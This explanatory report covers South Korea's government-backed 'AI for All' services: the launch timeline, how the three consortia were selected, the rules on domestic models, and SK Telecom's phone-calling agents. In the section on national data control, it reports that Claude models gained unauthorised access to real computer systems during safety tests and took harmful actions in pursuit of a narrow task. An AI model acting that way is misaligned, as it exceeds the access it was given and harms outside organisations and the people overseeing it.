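# AI for All: South Korea's public AI services built on domestic models

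## What is due to launch on 15 December 2026, and why

AI for All (모두의 AI) is a South Korean government project, led by the Ministry of Science and ICT, that aims to give everyone in the country AI services running on models from Korean companies. Three consortia, groups of companies and institutions that bid together under one lead company, have each developed a service. All three are due to open to the public on 15 December 2026 under the project's name. The lead companies are SK Telecom, a mobile operator; Kakao, which runs the messenger KakaoTalk; and KT, which sells telephone, internet and television connections. The government contributes computing power.

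Most Koreans who use AI rely on free versions of foreign chatbots, which cap daily use. The ministry wants the project to offer these users something better. President Lee Jae-myung also argues that Korean data should stay under Korean control. Both arguments have weak points, and Lee supported his by citing an incident that is hard to identify.

### The announcement

Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, told the Cabinet on 1 December that the service would launch on 15 December. AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), a Reuters summary of the meeting, mentions a chatbot that will help users with government business such as taxes and certificates, detect their location and offer services based on it.

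AI for All is due to launch this month, but it is being developed in stages and may not reach its finished form until the end of 2027, according to Minister Bae's remarks in 송 (2026), *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. The government's own AI services will join it gradually.

The ministry then confirmed in a statement on 2 December that the three services would launch together and that each company was still carrying out a final review, as The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports. The ministry and the consortia chose AI for All from several candidates for a shared brand, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, 대국민 AI 브랜드 확정…15일 동시 출시*. The ministry had already used the name for the project since July. Some official English pages translate it as "AI for Everyone".

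송 writes that on 1 December the beta test was running for people involved in the services. Few outsiders have tried them, so most of what the public knows about the features comes from the ministry and the companies.

### Models, chatbots and agents

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that many different products can use it. SK Telecom's A.X K2 and Kakao's Kanana are examples. People normally use a foundation model through a chatbot, a product that passes their questions to the model and shows them its answers.

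A chatbot can tell someone who needs proof of address which certificate to get and where to apply. An agent would also submit the application and deliver the certificate, which it can do only if the government's systems accept its request. An agent's mistakes matter more than a chatbot's wrong answers, which the user can ignore, because the agent may already have sent a wrong application to an office.

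Bae told the Cabinet that AI for All would combine general chatbots like those global companies offer with agents connected to government systems, The Korea Herald reports. All three consortia also want their agents to handle private errands such as bookings, according to 김 (2026), in *[모두의 AI] 전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다…의미와 남은 과제는*.

### From campaign pledge to launch

The launch date is five months after the public announcement and less than four months after the ministry chose the companies.

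- **2025:** Lee campaigns for the presidency and takes office in June. AI for All was one of the core pledges, according to 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*.
- **13 July 2026:** Bae presents the plan at the national fiscal strategy meeting, which Lee chairs. Everyone should learn AI as they learn the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, the minister says in 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*. The plan is for a chatbot and a public-service agent by the end of the year, and agents for the whole population from 2027.
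- **28 August:** The ministry selects SK Telecom, Kakao and KT from six competing consortia.
- **September and October:** The three consortia are to sign agreements with the government and begin beta tests. The July plan had put the beta in late September; SK Telecom aims for October.
- **1 and 2 December:** Bae gives the Cabinet the launch date, and the ministry confirms the shared brand.
- **15 December:** The three services are due to open.

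### The access gap

About 23 million Koreans use generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, according to a 2025 survey of internet use. The ministry says that 21 million of them stay on free versions of foreign services such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. 김 reports both figures. That leaves about 2 million who pay for a foreign service or use a Korean one. More than half of the country's roughly 52 million people do not use generative AI.

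Twenty-one million people already have a free chatbot, and most of the others could get one today. A Korean service cannot charge less, which at first seems to weaken the case for the project.

The government argues that free foreign chatbots are a poor substitute for paid ones because they limit daily use, which gives people who pay for stronger models a growing advantage. The ministry therefore promised a free chatbot with no usage limits, Koh (2026) reported in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* on the government's English website. Koh adds that a foreign company can raise its subscription price or end a service at any time.

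Bae nearly conceded the objection on 1 December, when the minister told the Cabinet that another free version like the existing ones would have no merit, and that the appeal is getting something close to a paid version for free. If that is the argument, it depends on the quality of the services. Bae puts their performance at 90% of that of foreign paid versions. Kim Dong-hwan, who heads the Korean AI company 42Maru, said in August that Korean models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones.

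It also depends on capacity. This year the government is supplying the three consortia with 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs, chips used to train and run AI models. If all 23 million current users switched, there would be one chip for about every 45,000 people. The comparison is crude, since people do not all write at once and the consortia can add their own hardware. Still, 김 counts infrastructure among the project's unsolved problems. Even without formal limits, a service that becomes very slow in the evening would restrict use.

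Daily caps don't affect people who use no AI at all. Some of them probably have no interest in it, and others may find apps and accounts difficult. The plans look better suited to the second group. SK Telecom wants to offer its service by phone call and text message, Kakao inside a messenger that Koreans already use, and KT on television as well as in an app. These routes could reach people whom a free ChatGPT account has not reached. The agents could also help if they actually obtain a certificate instead of explaining how to apply for one.

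김 also points to gaps between businesses. Among large companies, 49% use AI, compared with 29% of small and medium-sized ones. The rate is 40% for firms in the Seoul region and 18% elsewhere. It is less clear that a public chatbot would change this. Small firms in the provinces can already use free chatbots, and their obstacles may have more to do with staff, training and suitable software. The consortia promise some help for small businesses, though, such as sales analysis and advice on state support.

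The argument depends on the services staying free or nearly free. But Lee said at the same Cabinet meeting that completely free use was undesirable, and the government has not decided what users will pay or get back.

### Control of national data

From the start, the project aimed to reduce dependence on foreign AI as well as narrow the digital divide, according to Koh. On 1 December, President Lee said South Korea was developing public AI to protect national security and prevent leaks of national data. Lee cited a breach involving Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is known for finding security flaws in software. AsiaOne quotes Lee as saying, "Our data should be managed by us, utilised by us."

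The AsiaOne report does not specify the breach. At least three events in 2026 could have prompted the remark, and they support different conclusions.

The closest match to "breach" is a set of accidents during safety testing. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, affecting three outside organisations, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an error in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search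 of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that in all the incidents known by then, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards because they were being tested. The company blames its own operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

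If Lee meant one of these incidents, it does little to support the case for a domestic chatbot. The incidents show that an AI model can break into someone else's computers, and a Korean bank would be just as exposed to such a model if all its customers used a Korean chatbot. A domestic service might instead reduce the risk that a foreign company loses or misuses what Koreans type into its product.

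Korean officials also use "Mythos incident" to mean the arrival of the model itself, which found software flaws that people had missed for 27 years and raised fears that AI could defeat existing defences. Ha Jung-woo, vice chair of the presidential council on AI strategy, used the phrase this way on 31 August, according to 최 and 안 (2026), *하정우 "미토스 이후 AI 안보 중요성 더 커져⋯정책 설계 넘어 성과 내야"*. If Lee meant it this way too, he was making a point about defence against hacking. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026) reports that worries about access to foreign models have sped up Seoul's push to control the systems that defend critical infrastructure. A chatbot that helps with taxes has no obvious part in this, and the government has a separate plan for defence against hacking, a Korean model trained intensively on security data.

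The remaining possibility is the export control that the US government placed on Mythos 5 in June and had partly lifted by mid-July. On 16 July Lee told ministries to prepare as if access would be cut off, and compared South Korea to a household whose gate is guarded by someone else, who may take offence, throw the gate open and leave (서, 2026, *李대통령 "미토스 접근 막힌다고 보고 대비해야"⋯배경훈 "GPU 지원 있으면 미토스급 모델 개발"*). Ha warned in August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*).

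This is the best evidence of the three for the project, though it concerns access rather than leaked data. It shows that Washington can take a leading model away from Korean users at short notice. If that happened, AI for All would still give people an everyday chatbot, but it would not replace Mythos for a bank that wanted to check its own software. In July Bae said that Korean developers could match Mythos if they had about 10,000 GPUs. Each company in the state's separate programme for foundation models had 753 at the time.

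### What rules on foreign services could do instead

South Korea could also try to protect its data by regulating foreign services more strictly. Lee has asked for such rules. On 11 September, after a leak at Tving, a Korean streaming service, he called for public bodies and companies, both domestic and foreign, to take more responsibility for personal data (최, 2026, *李대통령, 티빙 개인정보 유출에…“법·원칙에 따라 엄중한 책임 물어야”*). In principle, such rules could limit what a foreign chatbot company stores, ban it from training models on Korean conversations and allow fines after a leak.

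A domestic service does offer some things that regulating foreign services cannot. No Korean law can make an American company serve Korean users once the US government forbids it, and a company that dislikes Korea's rules can leave. Data on servers abroad may also be subject to foreign law, whatever Korean law requires.

The second half of Lee's sentence, "utilised by us", requires more than a rule that stops foreign developers from learning from Korean conversations, because such a rule does not give Korean developers any conversations to learn from. Lee reasoned on 1 December that frequent use produces training data, so heavy users should get more in return. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, had made a related argument in July. He wrote that AI does not improve by itself once somebody has bought it, and that the state should carry the risk of early adoption and withdraw when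 the market can stand on its own. *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”* (최, 2026) presents this as a plan for AI sovereignty. It is at least as much an industrial policy, since the argument for it does not depend on foreign chatbots leaking data.

Data held in South Korea is not necessarily safe either. *李 "금융권 해킹, 피해 최소화에 필요 인력 자원 신속·집중 투입"* (문, 2026) reports that on 6 October Lee told the Cabinet that financial and public institutions had suffered repeated leaks of personal data, and that some of the hackers appeared to have used AI. AI for All could make leaks more harmful, because its agents are meant to handle more sensitive material than an ordinary chatbot does. SK Telecom, for example, plans to use people's health records to suggest medical care.

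A domestic service can protect only the data of people who choose to use it. On 21 October Lee published a post on X titled "I asked Gemini", using the answer from Google's chatbot to rebut critics in a dispute over which law-enforcement chiefs may attend Cabinet meetings. The criticism that followed in *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026) was that he had relied on a commercial chatbot where a formal legal opinion would have been usual. The post also shows how ordinary foreign AI has become in South Korea, even for the president. On 1 December Lee acknowledged that the country needs its own model for national security, but that people will use it only if it performs well and offers them some benefit.

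## How three companies were chosen, and the rules they must meet

The government judged the bids mainly on how many people the services would reach and how well they would work, with more weight on reach. It also required the companies to rely mostly on Korean models, although in July officials had not yet decided how to measure that.

### The call for bids

The science ministry and the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a public body, opened the call on 13 July, the day Bae presented the plan. Bids were due on 11 August, but the deadline moved to 18 August.

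Officials explained the terms at a briefing in Seoul on 21 July, and 안 (2026) printed their answers to questions in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*. Each bidder had to propose a general chatbot, an agent for public services and some specialised agents that drew on its own strengths. The public-service agent is meant to find services a person may need, check whether they qualify and apply on their behalf.

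Bidders also had to plan a separate AI for All service. They could connect it to their existing platforms, but adding a few AI functions to those platforms would not be enough. Bids scored higher the more they used domestic models, according to 박 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*.

Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official at the briefing, admitted that the timetable was tight but said the companies would build services on existing models, which takes less time than developing a model.

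### Six bids, and none from Naver

Lee Jong-geun expected about ten bids, and six arrived, four from consortia and two from single companies. The table draws on 남 (2026), *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은*, and 서 (2026), *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*.

| Lead bidder | Partners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 19, including Shinhan Card, Hana Card and T Map Mobility | Won |
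| Kakao | 14, including LG AI Research, LG Uplus and Seoul National University Hospital | Won |
| KT | 16, including the AI developer Upstage, the search portal Daum and the broadcaster EBS | Won |
| ESTsoft | At least 7, including the cloud company Megazone and Polaris Office | Lost |
| Genon | None | Lost |
| MKD | None | Lost |

ESTsoft makes widely used Korean utility and antivirus programs, and based its bid on its experience serving the public. Genon already had XENA, a portal open since May that gathers various AI services in one place, and said it could quickly turn it into an AI for All service. MKD offered Keural, a platform that businesses use to answer questions from their own documents and automate office work.

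Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search portal, did not bid. 박 reported that its cloud subsidiary was still recruiting partners for its own bid on 9 August. By the deadline, the subsidiary had dropped out, as had the AI company Konan Technology. Both preferred to focus on business and public-sector customers, according to 이 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 공모 마감…네이버·코난 불참 속 통신 3사·AI 기업 총출동*. The project lacks one of the few Korean companies that could have matched the winners' access to the public.

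LG Uplus, the third national mobile operator, nearly competed separately. On the afternoon of the deadline, *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참* (서, 2026) still listed it as leading its own consortium. A few hours later, the ministry's list showed it as Kakao's partner.

Smaller AI companies had worried in July about competing with firms that already had data centres and millions of users. People in the industry told the reporter 김미정 that start-ups would need to join consortia. Liner, an AI search company that had planned to run the service side of a consortium, joined SK Telecom's consortium as a partner, while Upstage and Saltlux joined KT's.

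### The two rounds of evaluation

The ministry announced the winners on 28 August, ten days after bids closed. In the written round, evaluators considered how competitive each bidder's models and services were, and how it planned to use the GPUs and run the infrastructure. The bidders then gave presentations that included a video of a prototype, according to 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*. A video can't show how the service copes with unexpected questions or a million simultaneous users.

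김 gives the weights for the presentation:

- 50 points for the accessibility of the service and the plan for winning users
- 30 points for quality, stability and security
- 20 points for the contribution to the Korean AI industry

The last item gave bidders a reason to bring in Korean chip designers. A NIPA official said at the July briefing that including them could earn a bid extra credit because many are start-ups. Kakao's consortium includes the AI chip designer FuriosaAI, and KT's includes Rebellions, which also designs AI chips.

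Suppose one bid earns 90% of the 50 points for reach and 60% of the 30 points for quality, for a total of 63. A bid with the percentages reversed would earn 57, and even full marks for quality would raise it only to 60. To overcome the original six-point gap, the second bid would have to outscore the first by more than six points on the remaining 20.

These marks are invented. The ministry withheld the real scores and ranks at the bidders' request, so outsiders can't tell whether reach decided the result. The outcome is consistent with that, since the winners were two telecoms operators and the owner of the country's main messaging app. The weights cover only the presentation, and evaluators had already considered the models in the written round, so quality may have counted for more overall than 30 points in 100 suggests.

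### Was it sound to favour reach?

There is a good case for selecting companies for their reach. The state already supports the development of models through the national foundation model project, a contest begun in June 2025 in which Korean teams build models and the government eliminates some teams in stages. AI for All is supposed to get such models to the public. A company with a weak model can use someone else's, but it can't easily acquire a messaging app that most of the country opens every day.

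Reach also matters for people who use no AI, since they gain nothing from a slightly better chatbot they will never hear about. On quality, Lee Jong-geun said that the performance users notice matters more than benchmark results, and that people will abandon a service that performs badly.

But if that is right, reach mostly gets people to try a service once, and ChatGPT and Gemini remain available on the same phone. The evaluators also had to judge plans for winning users before the services had any, and an existing customer base is an uncertain guide. KT's consortium counts more than 60 million users across its partners' services, but none of them has yet chosen KT's AI. The count is also larger than South Korea's population, so it must include many people more than once.

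Security shares 30 points with quality and stability. A leak or a faulty agent does more damage the more people use the service, so the bids with the greatest reach needed the closest scrutiny on security. The scoring scale works against this because it lets reach make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

Adding the marks for reach and quality is questionable, because the public benefit depends on both together. A bid with full marks for reach and only 20% for quality would receive 56 points. One with 60% for reach and 80% for quality would receive 54, though it would probably do far more good. A minimum mark for quality would prevent this. The written round may have served that purpose, but neither 김 nor 안 and 정 mention a minimum.

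On balance, it was reasonable to give reach a large share of the marks for this project, but it is harder to defend giving it two-thirds more marks than quality, stability and security combined, especially since the government's main worry is whether people will prefer these services to foreign ones.

### What counts as a domestic model

The call has three limits, which press reports often shorten to "50% and 30%":

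- At least 50% must come from domestic models that meet the independence criteria of the national foundation model project. One of these concerns training a model from scratch, instead of adapting an existing one.
- At least 30% must come from domestic models developed by other companies.
- Foreign models may supply no more than 20%.

A bidder does not have to use its own model for the 50%. Lee Jong-geun pointed out that the call does not use the words "own model", and said a company without one could use another Korean company's model if that model met the criteria. The company could pay to send requests to the model, use an openly released version or negotiate the right to use it. Any of these options would also satisfy the 30% requirement.

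A company that uses its own model can give it at most 70% of the work, because 30% must go to models from other Korean firms. But a company without its own model could apparently give all the work to a single outside supplier, even though the ministry introduced the 30% requirement to spread business among Korean developers.

A model can qualify without having survived the national contest, or even having entered it. Lee Jong-geun said that a company could have its model recognised if the company judged that it met the criteria, so companies make the first judgement about their own models. This matters for Kakao and KT, two of the chosen companies, because both had failed to win places in the contest.

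#### Percentages of what?

At the July briefing, Lee Jong-geun said the ministry was considering counting output tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that make up a model's answers. Under this method, if a service generated a billion tokens in a day, at least 800 million would have to come from domestic models. The proposal was under review, and 서 repeated the percentages in August without saying what they measure. A ministry official also told 김미정 that the figures were a policy standard, not a precise technical calculation.

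The choice of measure could change the result considerably. Suppose an agent uses a foreign model to work out the steps of a difficult task, which takes 200 tokens, and then a domestic model to write an 800-token answer. The service is 80% domestic by output tokens, which meets the limit, but only 50% domestic by number of requests. A foreign model could do the hardest part of every task while the service stayed within the token limit.

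Images and speech make the count harder because models divide them into tokens differently. One AI company employee complained to 김미정 that the standard was numerically unclear and that nobody could check it continuously. Until the ministry publishes a method and audits the services, the percentages are better read as a statement of intent than as a measurement.

#### Where foreign models are allowed

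Companies may use foreign models within the 20% limit only for functions that domestic models can't easily provide, such as difficult reasoning or multimodal work, which combines text with images or sound. 박 reports that the guide for bidders limits such use to the "necessary minimum". The state will not pay the fees for foreign models, so the companies also have a financial reason to avoid them.

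Even so, another person at an AI company told 김미정 that allowing foreign models in a taxpayer-funded project contradicted the aim of AI sovereignty. The government has addressed who pays the fees, but two other worries remain. Difficult reasoning and image analysis are among the features people might most want from a better chatbot, and a new American export restriction could remove them at short notice.

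The other worry is that users' questions could leave the country, which President Lee says the project should prevent. This happens if a consortium sends requests to a foreign company's servers, but not if it runs a foreign model with openly released weights on Korean servers. The limits apply equally to both cases because they are based on where a model was made, not where it runs.

But under a ban, the services would have to omit any functions Korean models can't yet handle or offer poor versions of them, and users could go back to a foreign chatbot that receives all their data. A small foreign share is a sensible compromise if the companies tell users when a request goes abroad. Combining models from several suppliers still makes the services harder to build and run, as 남 notes.

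### How the government divides the GPUs

The July plan for this year's 512 GPUs was to give two winners 256 each or, if there were three, 256 to the top-ranked bidder and 128 to each of the others. The ministry chose three. Officials had said they might adjust the numbers based on the companies' requests and the evaluation results, but 안 and 정 reported the same 256, 128 and 128 after the selection.

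The published GPU allocations do not show which company came first, because they are listed by rank without company names. 안 and 정 list the winners in Korean alphabetical order. A company that disclosed receiving 256 GPUs would reveal that it had come first, since the second and third companies received 128 each.

The uneven split matters because all three companies must offer their basic services without usage caps. With equal numbers of users, the top-ranked company would have twice as many state-supplied chips per user as each of the other two. Those two would have to use their own hardware, run smaller models or accept slower answers.

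Lee Jong-geun said that this year's chips were for developing and launching services. The ministry was willing to allow some use for improving them but had not yet set the exact limits. Officials also spoke of supporting the infrastructure for five years and providing budget funding for the services from 2027, according to *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것* (김, 2026).

### What the companies must deliver

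In return for this support, the call and the briefing set out several other duties:

- The essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent must be free.
- The companies may not cap the use of those functions.
- They must run a beta test, which the call scheduled for September, and open the full service to the whole population in December.
- They must store and manage user data themselves, and are responsible for leaks and errors.

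The first two duties cover only essential functions, so they are narrower than the promise of free, unlimited AI suggests. Companies may charge for specialised or advanced functions, or fund them with advertising. What must be free therefore depends on which functions the ministry counts as essential. If it treats restaurant bookings as specialised, for example, a company could charge for them while keeping its chatbot free. President Lee's remark on 1 December that completely free use was undesirable has made even the basic promise less certain.

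The companies must run a beta test, but the requirement is loose. Lee Jong-geun said that a company could open its test to everyone in September or expand it in stages, and that each would agree the details with the government. A test limited to people involved in the services, like the one under way on 1 December, may therefore satisfy the rules, but it gives the ministry much less evidence than a public test would about how the services will handle use by the general public.

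The companies could lose their place in the project. Lee Jong-geun said that the government should not keep supporting a service that performs poorly, and should consider choosing a new company after an annual review if very few people use it. In July this was only an idea. If the ministry adopts it, it should also check how often the agents complete tasks correctly, since a company with a popular messenger or television service could attract many users to a mediocre AI.

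## SK Telecom: AI by phone call and text message

SK Telecom has named its service 에이닷올, roughly "A-dot-all" (a transliteration, not an official English spelling). The name builds on A. (에이닷, "A-dot"), the company's existing AI assistant, which has about 10 million monthly users. People will be able to use the new service through an app or a website, or by calling or texting a designated number that an AI will answer, according to *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026).

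SK Telecom also wants the AI to call restaurants, clinics and public offices on the user's behalf. This is the most unusual and least certain part of the plan. The function was still in development in mid-October. In November, Korea's three mobile operators, including SK Telecom, restricted what AI agents can do when they phone the operators' customer centres.

### Why a phone number

SK Telecom hopes that calls and texts will bring in older people and others with little experience of AI, as 서 (2026) explains in *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡·…'모두의 AI' 3사3색*. Almost everyone already knows how to make a phone call, but to use a chatbot app, a person has to find it, install it, usually create an account and type on a small screen.

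The company has some experience with this group. Its AI Care programme uses AI speakers and automated phone calls to support older people who live alone, according to Telecompaper's *SKT's AI care service for elderly people wins govt award*. But answering a routine check-up call is easier than calling a machine to explain a problem. People would also need to know what the AI can do, which an app can show in a menu.

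Voice has other drawbacks. A caller can't look back at an address or compare five clinics on a screen, and an AI may mishear someone who speaks quietly or in a strong dialect. SK Telecom could reduce the first problem by texting the details after each call, since it is building both channels.

AI for All is meant for the whole population, so customers of other mobile operators should be able to call the number too. Outgoing calls may be harder to offer these customers, because SK Telecom plans to have the AI call from the user's own number, which is presumably simpler when SK Telecom runs the line. LG Uplus is preparing a separate phone service with Kakao.

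### One call, from dialling to result

Yoon Hyun-sang, who is in charge of planning for A., described the outgoing calls at a seminar in Seoul on 14 October. 김 (2026) reports the details in *'모두의 AI' 16일 정부 첫 점검…SKT·KT·카카오가 꺼낸 승부수는*. Together with the dial-in number, a restaurant booking would go roughly like this:

1. The user dials the service's number and asks the AI for a table for four on Saturday evening.
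2. The AI looks for suitable restaurants, and the user picks one.
3. The AI calls the restaurant from the user's number and tells the owner that it is an AI agent acting for that person.
4. It asks whether a table is free at that time for four people. It can also ask about parking, a private room or bringing a dog.
5. The AI tells the user what the restaurant answered.

Yoon did not explain how the last step would work. The user might get a call or text afterwards, or stay on the line, which could be tedious if the restaurant is slow to pick up.

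Many companies would make such bookings through an API, a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's. Yoon objects that an API covers only what the booking company supports. A phone call can also reach a restaurant that isn't on a booking platform, and the owner can answer unusual questions. The same function could make personal calls, for example to tell a user's family that the user will be home late and ask whether they need anything.

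More can go wrong in a call, though. Yu Kyung-sang, who heads SK Telecom's AI division, acknowledged in a company column that small errors can build up over the steps of a task. As a hypothetical example, if each of the five steps above worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole booking would succeed only 77% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 95% of the time. A chatbot that usually answers well can therefore still be a poor agent.

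Yu therefore wants to judge AI for All by the number of completed tasks instead of conversations, as 안 (2026) reports in *SKT AI CIC장 "모두의 AI, 대화 아닌 '완료된 일'로 평가돼야"*. Kim Ji-hoon, the head of SK Telecom's AI business, made the same argument in a September interview, *SKT "AI가 대신 전화해 병원·택시 예약⋯실행형 에이전트로 승부"* (서, 2026). He added that getting people to return within a week is much harder than getting them to try a service once.

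This is a better measure than the number of users, but neither executive set a target for it. The company's numerical targets are 5 million monthly users by the end of 2026 and 10 million in 2027. The company would also need to define a completed task carefully. If the AI books a table for the wrong Saturday, its own records may show a success, and the user may not find out until they arrive at the restaurant.

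### Health records and hospital visits

SK Telecom plans to have the AI use a person's check-up, treatment and prescription records to explain health information, and then help them find a hospital and book an appointment. 안 and 정 listed these functions in August. For example, a user could ask what a high check-up reading means and then book a visit to discuss it.

A prototype that uses Goodoc, a Korean healthcare company in the consortium, combines a hospital search with an outgoing call. The user looks for a hospital open at night, and the AI phones it to ask how many people are waiting, which a search often doesn't show. SK Telecom also plans to add directions from Tmap, a navigation service, according to *'모두의 AI' 연내 출시 속도…3개 컨소시엄 핵심 전략은* (김, 2026).

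The waiting-room call is probably safer than the prescription explanation, since a patient loses some time if the AI gets the number wrong but may take the wrong dose if it misreads a prescription. A caller who hears the explanation once has little chance to check it. For medicines, the AI would do better to read out the recorded instructions and refer further questions to a pharmacist.

A relative or a thief could call from the user's phone, so the number alone should not be enough to give access to someone's medical history. In October SK Telecom was still examining problems with identity checks, security and payments. Strict identity checks would protect the records, but they could also bring back the passwords and codes that drive some older people away from apps.

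### When businesses restrict AI callers

The AI app Pickle already phones customer centres for its users, who can follow the conversation live or read a summary later. In response, SK Telecom, KT, LG Uplus and Naver have limited what AI callers can do, as 안 (2026) explains in *"고객님, AI세요?"⋯통신사, AI에이전트 전화에 어떻게 대응하나*.

The companies' staff may still answer an AI caller's general questions, but if a request requires an identity check, they phone the account holder directly. The companies say they can't verify that the customer authorised the AI to act, or for which tasks. A human representative can bring a power of attorney and an identity card, but no equivalent procedure exists for an AI. The companies also complain that AI callers repeat questions and ask unnecessary ones, which keeps other customers waiting.

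Some of these objections apply to SK Telecom's own design, and the company would be asking other organisations to trust its AI more than it trusts Pickle. A call from the user's number identifies the line, but not what the user has allowed the AI to do. A tax office would therefore have good reason to refuse to discuss someone's file with the AI.

This is much less of a problem for restaurants, which routinely take bookings from strangers and can answer questions about parking without revealing anything private. But an owner may hang up on a machine during the dinner rush, and false bookings would soon make others do the same. A public office could tell the AI its opening hours or which documents to bring, but it would need some proof of authority before changing a record or discussing a personal case.

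Companies are also restricting agents outside phone calls. Korail, the national railway, has blocked Pickle and other automated programs from its ticketing system, according to 유 (2026) in *소비자는 편한데, 기업은 난색···'AI 에이전트'에 빗장거는 이유*. On the other side of the dispute, 서 (2026) asks in *"AI가 AI와 거래하는 시대"…막 오른 AI 에이전트 경제* why consumers should not use AI to make enquiries when companies use it to answer them.

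That is a fair point for simple enquiries, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if an AI cancels the wrong contract. The companies say current law gives no uniform answer. The science ministry is considering changing the country's AI law to define and regulate agents. In the meantime, SK Telecom could avoid the worst cases by having the AI gather information and asking the user to confirm anything binding.

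### What testers could use, and what comes later

The closed beta began on 16 October with staff from consortium companies and public bodies, according to 유 (2026) in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*. SK Telecom had said it would open only the basic chatbot and its search functions at first. The table shows the latest status reported for each main function.

| Function | Status |
|---|---|
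| Basic chatbot and search | Planned for the October beta |
| Calling or texting the AI | Announced as a main feature of the service |
| Phoning a hospital about waiting times | Shown in a prototype |
| Phoning restaurants and family members | In development in October |
| Issuing 83 kinds of certificate through government systems | In development in November |
| Explaining health records and booking hospitals | Planned |
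| Specialised agents for particular fields | Planned from 2027 |

In September Kim said that the company had to prepare a chatbot, a public-service assistant and a few working agent functions by the end of the year. By late November, 최 and 윤 were reporting that all three consortia would concentrate on general chatbots this year and connect specialised agents from next year. A few agent functions could still arrive in December, but the AI may not be able to phone restaurants for callers on the first day.

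Launching little more than a chatbot would be risky for SK Telecom because its A. assistant already offers one. Bae warned the three companies in September that people would be very disappointed if the new services hardly differed from those the operators and platforms already had. Phone access would clearly set SK Telecom's new service apart if it works well.

Yoon said SK Telecom preferred to release its service quickly and improve it in response to customers because global technology companies were moving so fast. This makes sense for a chatbot but is harder to justify for a service that calls other people. A restaurant owner could end up holding a table for a customer who never comes, without having agreed to take part in a test. SK Telecom would also learn much more about its central idea from testing with people in their seventies, including some who don't use smartphones, than from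 a trial among staff.

### Partners and models

The consortium has 20 members including SK Telecom itself, as 박 (2026) notes in *SKT, '모두의 AI' 컨소시엄 출범…의료·돌봄·교육 등 8개 특화 서비스 개발*. Another 11 companies and institutions have signed separate cooperation agreements, which brings the total to 31. 서 (2026), in *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산*, names some of the members:

- **Search:** Liner
- **Payments:** Shinhan Card and Hana Card
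- **Transport:** T Map Mobility
- **Health:** Goodoc and Soundable Health
- **Education:** Elice Group
- **Public data:** Persona AI
- **AI security:** AIM Intelligence

These partners matter most for the agents, which would need a card company's help to pay for a taxi, for example.

The main model is SK Telecom's own A.X K2, whose team came first by less than a point in the August round of the national foundation model project. The company is also testing Upstage's Solar, LG AI Research's EXAONE and a model from Motif Technologies, and plans to give each type of task to the model that handles it best. Upstage belongs to KT's consortium and LG AI Research to Kakao's, so SK Telecom may end up relying on its competitors' partners. Kim said the company would see how far it could get with Korean models alone before using any of the 20% that the rules allow for foreign ones.

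SK Telecom also wants to send easy requests to smaller models. Kim gave the example of a user just saying hello, which doesn't require an expensive model. Besides saving money, this could shorten pauses in phone conversations, because a pause that is tolerable in a chat window can make a caller think the line has gone dead.

### The November survey

SK Telecom surveyed 1,064 of its own subscribers and found that 84.6% intended to use its service after the launch. That figure combines the 24.3% who actively wanted to try it with the 60.3% who said they would like to use it if they had the chance (홍, 2026, *SKT '모두의AI' 기대감 높다...가입자 10명 중 8명 "이용 의향"*). The second group's answer is weak evidence of future use because nobody has used the service yet.

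SK Telecom had about 22.5 million mobile lines in June. If the sample represented them all and each line belonged to one person, the keen group would be about 5.5 million people, slightly more than the company's target for the end of 2026. With the less committed group added, the total would be 19 million. The lower figure is the more useful guide to early demand, but even that is too high if some of the keen group never use the service.

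The survey has other weaknesses. 홍 does not explain how SK Telecom chose the respondents, and 80.4% of them had already heard of AI for All, so they may have been more interested in it than most people. The respondents were also SK Telecom subscribers, so the results are weak evidence of what KT or LG Uplus customers think. SK Telecom carried out the survey before 1 December, when President Lee objected to completely free use, so some respondents may have assumed they would never have to pay.

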